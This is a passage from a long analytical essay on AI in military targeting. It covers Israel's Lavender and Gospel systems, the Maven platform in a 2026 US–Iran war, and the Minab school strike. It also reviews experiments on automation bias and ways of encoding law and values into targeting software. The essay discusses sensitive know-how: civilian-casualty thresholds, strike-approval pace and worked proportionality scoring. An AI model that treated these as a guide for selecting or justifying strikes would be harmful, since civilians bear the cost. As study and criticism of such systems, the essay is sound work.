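At this pace, officers also rely more on judgements made in advance. An officer with 72 seconds can check whether a strike falls within a limit on expected civilian casualties, but has little time to reconsider whether that limit is appropriate for the house being targeted.

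### Israel's Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed public claims about review times in a war concern two Israeli systems. The journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine in 2023 and 2024, described Gospel as software that recommends buildings to attack and Lavender as software that marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the May 2021 war, compared with about 50 a year produced by staff before.

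Abraham's account of Lavender relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war that began in October 2023. A manual check of several hundred names found that about 10 percent were marked wrongly, and the army then let officers treat the list largely as settled. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and officers said the main check was whether the person was a man.

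If 10 percent of 37,000 marks were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds per mark, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The content of the check matters even more than its length. Confirming that a target is male catches a woman whom the software marked by mistake, but not a man who merely shares a fighter's name, however long the check takes.

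The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. Such a database could still produce a long list of names, so the main disagreement is about what the analysts did with the names. The military's logs of who reviewed each name, for how long and with what result could largely settle this, but Israel has not published them.

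A New York Times investigation from December 2024, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, reported that from 7 October 2023 mid-ranking officers could approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack but said that it followed the law. People, not software, chose the limit of 20, but such a limit does far more harm when a force has thousands of names to apply it to. If the officers' account is right, scale displaced two judgements in Gaza. Officers no longer seriously asked whether each man was a fighter, and a general order had largely settled how many of his neighbours they could put at risk.

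### Targets processed and targets struck in Iran

Several large numbers have come out of the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and they are easy to confuse. One set concerns how many targets Maven can process. Katrina Manson, the author of *Project Maven*, said in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an unnamed official in her book who said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both statements reached the public through Manson, so they may well be a single claim.

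The other set of figures covers the targets that US forces struck. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and, according to a Pentagon figure in Business Standard's summary of the Financial Times, more than 2,000 in the first four days. The first-day figure is unrelated to the 1,000 targets a day that Maven could once process.

| | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Processing capacity before language models | 1,000 a day | 86 seconds |
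| Processing capacity with language models | 5,000 a day | 17 seconds |
| Struck on the first day | over 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| Struck over the next three days | roughly 1,000 | about 4 minutes |

Half of the strikes in the first four days came on the first day, which suggests that forces were working through a list prepared before the war. The later pace was well below what Maven could reportedly process, so something else, such as aircraft, missiles or commanders' decisions, probably limited the number of strikes.

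If the software proposes 5,000 targets and a force can strike 1,000, the surplus could help judgement, because officers can choose the most important targets and those that put the fewest civilians at risk. But officers could also come to see the other 4,000 as targets they lack the bombs to strike. Knowing how many proposed targets officers rejected, and why, would help to show which happened, but no such figure appears to be public.

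Most of the available testimony is about how scale weakens human checking. Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that they are becoming less able to verify it, and the experts in Business Standard's summary fear that AI may propose more targets than people can properly check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress at a hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. These are warnings from informed people, not measurements, but one of the first day's strikes is a strong reason to take them seriously.

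### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iran puts the total at 168, as Kommersant's *Bloomberg рассказал об ошибках США, приведших к атаке на школу в Иране* reports, and an earlier Bloomberg article put it at nearly 200. By the number of children killed, the strike was the deadliest American targeting error of this century.

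The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite images cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* show that by 2017 builders had finished the walls and entrances separating the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

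In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and noted them in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database, which still listed the school as a military site when the war began.

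NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, by which time commercial pictures had already shown the pitch. The public accounts don't explain this discrepancy.

The Pentagon has not released its own findings. Officials who took part in its inquiry described them to Bloomberg anonymously, and most other reports relay that account, so they do not independently confirm it. The officials described many small failures. The database was out of date, and an order for an overwhelming first assault left staff less time to finalise targets. Some personnel relied too heavily on AI. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and Central Command had one such specialist left at the time. The rules did not require this review, but the officials thought it could have reduced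 the risk.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, a duty under Article 57 of the Additional Protocol, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. The White House responded to the report by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and President Trump said in July that nobody might ever be able to say what happened.

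According to Business Standard, the Financial Times said in March that it was unclear whether AI had played any part. The officials have since said that the incorrect entry went into Maven along with other potential targets, and that the school was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing a proposed target list and assessing whether each target fitted the operation's aims. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that, before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of this work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why.

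Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. That may accurately describe its contract. But two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract, and users decided what to check based on what they believed.

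Public accounts of the strike don't establish whether an algorithm ranked the school highly or the software merely passed it along with its old label. They also don't show whether anyone opened the school's record in the last days before the strike, or for how long. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school independently.

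The older methods had also failed. People wrote the wrong entry, kept the 2019 remark in a separate system and reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting the record. A staff of 2,000 using the same database might have ordered the same strike. In March, a former senior defence official told the Financial Times that the school might have been on target lists for years and that someone should have flagged it before the strike.

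More data would very probably have helped this decision. The analyst's remark existed, and so did recent images of the school, which operated openly. Central Command had a platform with well over a hundred sources, but the remark never reached its target list. If the two intelligence systems had been connected, the remark could have reached the people who chose the targets. Minab is therefore a strong argument for the kind of data-sharing that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend, and also a warning about processing more targets with fewer people.

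The order for more than 1,000 strikes in a day had the opposite effect. At half an hour per target, rechecking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours of work, which 20 analysts could finish in just over three eight-hour shifts. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could have allowed time for these checks. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. Nobody who approved the strike had to weigh the lives of 123 children against the value of a naval building, because the false record didn't mention any children. The rush removed some of the last chances to correct the record and make that value judgement.

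The full inquiry might answer some of the remaining questions. Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered it and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general's team submitted its report in April, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported in July that the Pentagon had held up a related review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to wait until after the elections to release the report, and that draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would seek to force its release. Hegseth said on 20 October that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out "when the time comes", according to the Russian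 state news agency RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026).

Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Some staff had wrongly assumed that the software already did something close to this. A person familiar with the new functions told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies, but the published accounts don't include a number. Knowing how many of those anomalies involved schools or clinics would help to show whether the Minab entry was a rare mistake or a common one.

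## How people use machine advice

Palantir's new functions may flag a doubtful record in Maven, but the flag protects a school only if the person who sees it acts on it. People can err by accepting wrong advice from a machine or by rejecting correct advice. Researchers have measured both errors, mostly in tasks where people recognise aircraft, symbols or signs of cancer. Only a few experiments have asked people to decide whether a strike is justified or whose lives to save.

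### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to errors of commission and omission. An officer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, such as approving a strike on a grain truck that software has labelled a launcher. An error of omission is a failure to act because no alert appeared. For example, the officer might not look for people nearby because the screen shows no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

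Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define both tendencies relative to the machine's reliability. Appropriate reliance lies between them and means that people accept the machine's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, as far as they can tell at the time. The aim is therefore not to maximise trust, as *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out.

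How often someone accepts advice doesn't show whether they rely on it too much. Katrina Manson told GZERO Media about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, then came round to it and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared. He could see little of why the machine had flagged them. This single anecdote doesn't include how many of the targets were wrong, so he may have been biased or may have had a good tool. How little he knew of the reasons is more worrying than the clicking, because it would have made a mistake hard for him to recognise.

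Better software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program gets 100 of 1,000 labels wrong, and wary analysts catch 90 of the errors. A better program gets only 10 wrong, but analysts trust it and catch only 2. Ten errors remain with the first program and eight with the second, so 90 fewer software errors lead to only two fewer in the final labels.

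### What a successful team has to beat

For accuracy, a human-machine team is worth having if it does better than both the person alone and the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this "synergy" and call the easier achievement of beating the person alone "augmentation". A company that shows officers doing better with its software than without it has shown augmentation, but the software might have done even better without the officers.

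Suppose an officer working alone classifies 700 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, the software classifies 800 correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are then right about 560 vehicles and both are wrong about 60. The software alone is right about 240, and the officer alone is right about 140. If the officer answers first, sees the software's answer and may switch, the team's score is

700 + 240a − 140b,

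where a is the share of good corrections that the officer accepts and b is the share of bad ones.

| How the officer treats disagreements | a | b | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Switches half the time, at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 750 |
| Always switches | 1 | 1 | 800 |
| Switches more often when the software is right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 845 |

An officer who switches at random between their own judgement and the software's advice does better than they would alone, but worse than the software would alone. To do better than the software, an officer has to catch more of its mistakes than they add by rejecting good advice. That takes some ability to tell which cases the software has got wrong, which a general tendency to trust or distrust it doesn't provide.

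Vaccaro and colleagues applied this test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 results. They expressed differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large gain, but 0.23 lower than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (95 percent confidence interval for the loss: 0.07 to 0.39). The loss was 0.27 for tasks where people chose among fixed options, as an officer does with a ranked list of strikes. Teams showed a gain of 0.19 on tasks where people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but this could be due to chance.

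The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI did, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of one group of experimenters who used the same interface for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

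If this holds for war, it is a problem for the claimed division of labour. Once software is better than people at identifying launchers, a person who checks every label may lower the team's accuracy. The same could happen with the plans in the Air Force's DASH trials. But these findings are averages over very different experiments, all older than current models, and nearly all the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, not chance, so a particular crew with a particular program could do much better or worse than average.

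The test also needs a right answer, which experimenters have for photographs of birds but not for value judgements. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where an AI does not share human values. The stricter test makes sense for labelling the truck. But when the decision is whether to approve the strike, evidence that a machine predicts blast damage better than the officer would not show that the machine should decide how much damage is acceptable.

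### Advice about what is there

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports alarming results from a simulated drone war with 135 people in a university laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with that answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

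| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Reversed the decision to kill when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72% | 65% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

A machine's appearance made little difference to how often people changed their answers in an online experiment. They reversed 68 percent of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed with them, and 65 percent when a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box disagreed. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong.

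If a person and a machine make independent errors and disagree about half of all cases, at least one of them is guessing. Participants could in principle have noticed this, but they had only 12 trials and were never told who had been right. Online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so they may have thought they were the ones guessing. Military analysts who never learn whether the trucks they labelled were launchers are in a similar position, and could follow a bad program for a long time without realizing it.

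Holbrook and colleagues measured memory under uncertainty, and they say their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants did not have to weigh military gain against harm. But they were less likely to reverse an identification if they had first seen civilians than if they had first seen enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a game.

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, used advice they could check for themselves. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little relied on it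 too much, and those with the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the survey's quiz questions about it correctly, so the pattern is less informative about experts.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was a person or an AI.

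These rates are far below the 58 and 67 percent for the robot, partly because they include rounds in which the person was already wrong and so had no right answer to give up. Another likely reason is that participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the symbol in the drone game had vanished. The cadets may also have been better at the task. During practice, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing and so had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues think military education helps explain the difference, but they did not randomly assign anyone to that education, and AI changed rapidly in the three years between the two surveys.

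They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would be a high rate of algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials, and the analysis has 516. The advice was right in roughly half of these, about 258, so the 229 reported rejections would mean cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct answers. The count probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

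### From students to trained crews

Experiments on students and online volunteers can show that a mechanism exists, such as people deferring to a confident machine when they are unsure, but not how often it occurs among air-defence crews, who have more training, work under orders and may kill someone if they are wrong. Errors in a face-matching experiment had no bad consequences, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* notes that this may make people more willing to agree with an AI.

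Professional experience only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The readers could see each mammogram throughout, although reading a mammogram takes more interpretation than recognising the shape of a wing.

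In an undersea threat-detection task, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that people used an automatic cueing aid fairly sensibly but, during their alert hours, did no better with it than without it. Fatigue did not worsen detection with the aid, but it did make people more confident in their false alarms, so a tired crew might be harder to talk out of a mistake.

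Current language models may add to the problem because they give fluent reasons with their answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that the studies it covers did not test directly. However, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias with a state-of-the-art language model, even when it was wrong.

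### Advice about whose lives to save

In all of these tasks, a better answer meant a more accurate one. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) measured a value judgement instead. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped with intelligence and checking targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war with five options, ranging from saving every civilian, with about 6 million total deaths, to saving every soldier, with about 4 million.

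Each of the 62 cadets chose an option and then read the assistant's advice to minimise total deaths, which favoured the soldiers. Thirty changed their choice, and the proportion was nearly the same whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians at the price of more deaths overall, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Of the 30, 16 returned to their original choice and 14 ended with a different one.

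The advice contained no new facts about the war, so the cadets were changing how they weighed lives, or at least how they answered. This gives some support to Peter Layton's worry that machine advice can alter a commander's values. But people who change their answer twice in one sitting may have no firm view on such a strange question, or may be trying to cooperate. No group answered three times without advice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from that of repeated questions. The human adviser influenced the cadets about as much as the robot did, but the groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

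A much larger experiment suggests distrust of machines. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants approved strikes less readily when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially when collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the gap, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

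This experiment is the closest of these to the decision about the truck, because participants had to approve or refuse a strike that would harm civilians. However, it compares responses to human and machine recommendations. If people accept too many strikes recommended by human officers and slightly fewer recommended by software, they will appear averse to the machine while still approving too many strikes. Participants' caution about collateral damage does suggest that they were considering the harm as well as whether the target was correctly identified. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, but he measured their trust in AI, which may not match how they would act when given a list of targets.

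The Israeli result and the accounts of officers hurrying through Lavender's list of names could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Participants in an experiment have no backlog of targets and no superior telling them to treat the list as settled. Kahn and colleagues make a related distinction between bias in the person at the screen and decisions made higher up. If standing procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, bad approvals result from those higher decisions, and training staff to be more sceptical would change very little.

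Even if officers are sceptical of machine advice, a great deal of destruction might still follow. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Targeting software loosens that limit. The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky acknowledges, but experiments on single approvals would not detect this risk.

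### Changing what the screen shows

Designers can try to get people to check a machine's advice more by changing what appears on the screen and when. Kahn and colleagues write that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently.

One such design has officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors* describes the evidence that this reduces overreliance as preliminary. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments answered first and still reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Reversals might have been even more common if participants had seen the advice first, but the experiments didn't test this. Recording first answers also lets a force that later learns the truth work out how often its officers accept good corrections and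 bad ones, which it couldn't do from a log of final approvals alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying an AI's confidence had no significant effect on how teams performed. Warnings about errors may help more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared a group told the AI's percentage of errors, a group told its percentage of correct recommendations, and a control group told neither. The paper reports that warning people about errors reduced how much they adopted the AI's bias. However, an officer who knows only that one label in ten is wrong has a reason to be careful but doesn't know which label to doubt.

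Explaining a machine's advice can make people more likely to accept it without improving their decisions. Explanations had no significant effect on team performance in Vaccaro and colleagues' data. In the Israeli experiment, more detail about the machine's information made people relatively more willing to act on it and, according to the abstract, also promoted more thoughtful evaluation. The added willingness was good only if they should have approved those strikes. Drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

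A machine's explanation is probably most useful when it gives the officer something to check. If the explanation is "launch rails visible in the 09:40 image", an analyst can open the image and may discover that the rails are actually a stack of pipes. An explanation such as "resembles known launchers" gives the analyst nothing specific to check because it only restates the label.

Presenting contrary evidence could work in a similar way. In Minab, a recent image of the football pitch shown beside the "military" label might have led someone to question the record. For value judgements, Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing considerations at the same time, but their experiment presented them one after the other, always in the same order. The second recommendation changed so many answers that the order may matter a great deal. If an officer reads the case for a strike and then the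 case against it just before deciding, the designer who chose that order may have influenced the decision.

A delay is the simplest remedy to build. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to think before the recommendation appears, or showing it only when the person asks, but they did not test either idea. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. In the earlier strike example, a two-minute pause would take a twelfth of the officer's 24 minutes. The Patriot crews had only about a minute, so pausing would have amounted to deciding not to fire.

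### Does long reliance erode moral skill?

Ringquist and Thompson worry that officers who habitually defer to a machine may lose moral skill. They explain part of the danger with Aristotle's idea of *akrasia*, or weakness of will. An officer may know that she ought to think about the family behind the truck and still take the machine's quick answer because it is available. After a few hundred such choices, she may stop noticing that there is anything to think about.

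Their argument is philosophical, but one finding on a simpler skill fits part of it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In one experiment, the errors persisted over later trials and spread to ambiguous images. Relying on an AI can therefore change how people judge without it. But these people had learned a bad rule for sorting images, which is different from losing the ability to see what matters morally.

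The robot experiment, however, offers a little evidence that help from a robot does not quickly wear down moral judgement. After three months with their assistants, and before any moral advice, the cadets who had worked with a robot made almost the same choices as those who had worked with a person. Their average scores on the five-point scale were 2.35 and 2.20 respectively, and most chose a compromise, as people had in an earlier study of the same kind of dilemma. But three months is short, the groups were small, and nobody had asked the cadets the same question before the course. The scale also records only which option someone prefers, so it would not detect an officer who had stopped noticing a white sheet in a window.

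The argument from habit also holds only if officers get more practice at moral judgement without the software. The staff Cukor describes spent nearly all their time gathering data, so they got very little practice. If staff used the hours the software saves to argue about hard cases, they could become better at judging them. Ringquist and Thompson recommend that training with AI also teach people not to over-rely on it. For instance, a staff college could have students decide some cases without the software, much as airline pilots practise flying by hand. This would take little effort, so it would be a reasonable precaution even if the worry turns out to be exaggerated.

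## Building values into the machine

An officer who has learned to question a machine's advice still starts from advice that someone has already shaped. Engineers have tried to shape it deliberately, so that the software respects the law or recommends what a good commander would choose. Their four main methods are programming fixed limits, calculating proportionality, matching the software to a particular decision-maker, and turning the stated values of the people the software affects into technical requirements.

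### Fixed limits and the ethical governor

In US Army-funded research in 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, described an "ethical governor" for armed robots. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine from running too fast. Arkin intended it for robots that would fire without human approval, but software that only recommends strikes can use the same logic.

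The robot's ordinary software proposes an attack, and the governor checks the proposal before the weapon can fire. It compares the proposal with prohibitions that programmers have derived from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if any prohibition applies. It also looks for an obligation, which is an order to attack this kind of target. If the proposal passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and a firing position that would keep the harm within the limit for that target. If it finds none, the robot holds fire.

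In the truck example, the obligation comes from the commander's order to destroy launchers. If the software labels the truck "unknown vehicle", that order doesn't apply and the governor blocks the attack, even though no rule forbids it. The robot will therefore be too cautious if its list of orders is incomplete, but it can still be too aggressive if prohibitions are missing.

In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor withheld fire because cemeteries were protected places. Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the law better than soldiers do, partly because a robot feels no anger and does not need to shoot first to save itself. But the governor can only check its rules against the description of the scene it receives. The American target database listed the school in Minab as a military site, so a governor that relied on it would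 not have identified the site as a protected school.

Armed forces already set numerical limits that software could apply. One is the non-combatant casualty value, the number of expected civilian casualties at which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008 a value of 35 could require approval for an urban strike from as high as the US defence secretary. A program can check an estimate against that limit but can't make the estimate more accurate. A planner whose estimate is 36 may also be tempted to look for assumptions that lower it to 34 to avoid needing approval.

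Critics also object that nobody can list every case in advance. Suppose a doctor opens a clinic overnight in a grain shed near the yard. The shed is not on the no-strike list, and no programmer wrote a rule about sheds. The usual reply is that the software should stop and pass the case to a person whenever a scene doesn't fit its categories. This works if the drone films ambulances arriving at the shed, but footage of the shed alone would not trigger a stop. Stopping can also get people killed when a missile is approaching a ship, so this approach suits attacks that can wait.

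### Calculating proportionality

Proportionality requires someone to compare civilian harm with military advantage, whereas a ban on strikes near hospitals can be applied without weighing the two. Tomasz Zurek, a computer scientist, has worked with Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers in the Netherlands on models that would let a military device make this comparison. In their approach, an action can promote or damage values such as civilian safety to different degrees. The device can then compare possible attacks by their effects on each value and reject those that fail a legal test.

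A much simpler model than theirs can show what such a calculation requires. Its inputs are each option's military advantage, A, and expected civilian casualties, C. A weight, w, is the number of points of advantage that would justify one expected casualty. Each option's score is A − wC. The decision rule discards every option with a negative score and recommends the remaining option with the highest score.

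Suppose planners value destroying the launcher at 80 points tonight and 50 at midday tomorrow, because it could fire many more rockets in between. The large bomb has a 95 percent chance of destroying it, and the small bomb has a 70 percent chance. A is the value multiplied by the chance of success. The casualty figures come from the earlier example of the house behind the truck, and all the numbers are invented.

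| Option | A | C | Score if w = 50 | Score if w = 100 | Score if w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at night | 76 | 1.20 | 16 | −44 | −164 |
| Small bomb at night | 56 | 0.20 | 46 | 36 | 16 |
| Large bomb at midday | 47.5 | 0.30 | 32.5 | 17.5 | −12.5 |
| Small bomb at midday | 35 | 0.05 | 32.5 | 30 | 25 |

The model recommends the small bomb tonight if the weight is 50 or 100, and waiting until midday if it is 200. The large bomb at night passes the test at 50 and fails it at 100, so whoever sets the weight also decides whether the software treats that attack as permissible.

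Many lawyers and philosophers object to using any weight at all, because human lives and military advantage have no common scale. Part of the answer is that some comparisons don't need one. The small bomb at night offers more advantage and less expected harm than the large bomb at midday, so it is better whatever the weight. Other comparisons need only a rough weight. The small bomb at night scores highest for every weight between 20 and 140, so two officers whose weights differ by a factor of seven can still agree on what to do. Software could report that range without setting an exact weight.

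A defender of the model can add that an officer who refuses to name a weight still has to choose one of the four options, and that the choice implies a weight. An officer who picks the small bomb at night acts as if w were between 20 and 140. The critic can reasonably answer that this is one choice about one house, and that the officer never agreed to apply the same weight to a hospital or a bridge. The objection is strongest when the recommendation changes within the range of weights that reasonable people hold. The model can identify such cases, but a person then has to decide.

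The score also depends on facts the model may not have. If the second family from the earlier example is in the house and nobody goes out, the small bomb's expected casualties are 0.55 at either hour, and every option fails at a weight of 200. Software that still assumed a household of five would recommend the midday strike with a passing score of 25.

### Matching the machine to a decision-maker

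When experienced people disagree about a hard case, any single weighting of values will suit only some of them. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions where experts don't agree on the right answer. It chose battlefield triage as a test case. Medics with more casualties than they can treat must choose whom to help first, and good medics make different choices.

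The method begins by measuring a person's attributes, which are tendencies that help explain their choices. Researchers present triage cases and record what the person does in each. One attribute is moral desert, the degree to which the person thinks a casualty's responsibility for the harm should affect how soon they get treatment. A medic who always treats the most badly hurt person first, even if that person caused the explosion, would score low on it.

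Engineers then adjust the software until its choices give a similar score. Brian Hu and colleagues showed one way to do this in 2024, using 62 triage scenarios and six attributes, including fairness and moral desert. They described the desired attribute in a language model's instructions, asked the model the same question several times and combined its answers in a weighted vote. The model needs no retraining, so one program could in principle take on a different profile for each medic.

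Software can match a medic's score and still make different choices. Suppose the medic and the software each give weight to blame in 4 of 20 test cases, so both score 0.20. If those are 4 different cases for each, they disagree in 8 of the 20. Comparing their choices case by case would reveal this.

DARPA measures success by whether people are willing to delegate decisions to the software. The hypothesis is that they will delegate more readily to a system that shares their attributes. Hu and colleagues tested whether language models could follow an attribute, which is a necessary step, but they did not test delegation. Even if people did delegate more to matching systems, that would only be evidence of trust, and people may trust a system because it shares their mistakes.

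The main objection to matching is that it copies a commander's faults. A medic who unconsciously neglects wounded prisoners would get software that neglects them too, and the software could repeat the fault at every aid station that used the profile. One reply is to combine matching with fixed limits, so that the software imitates the medic only among the options the law allows. The law requires medics to set priorities on medical grounds, which would rule out this fault. Another reply is to match the software to a group of respected medics, which would reduce the effect of one person's quirks but not of a prejudice the whole group shares.

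The profile may also be out of date. In the robot experiment with 62 military cadets, 30 changed their choice about whose lives to save after one piece of advice. If commanders' answers change that easily, researchers would have to measure them more than once before treating them as settled values. Triage is an easier setting for this method than targeting, because medics at least share the aim of saving their patients.

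### Turning stated values into requirements

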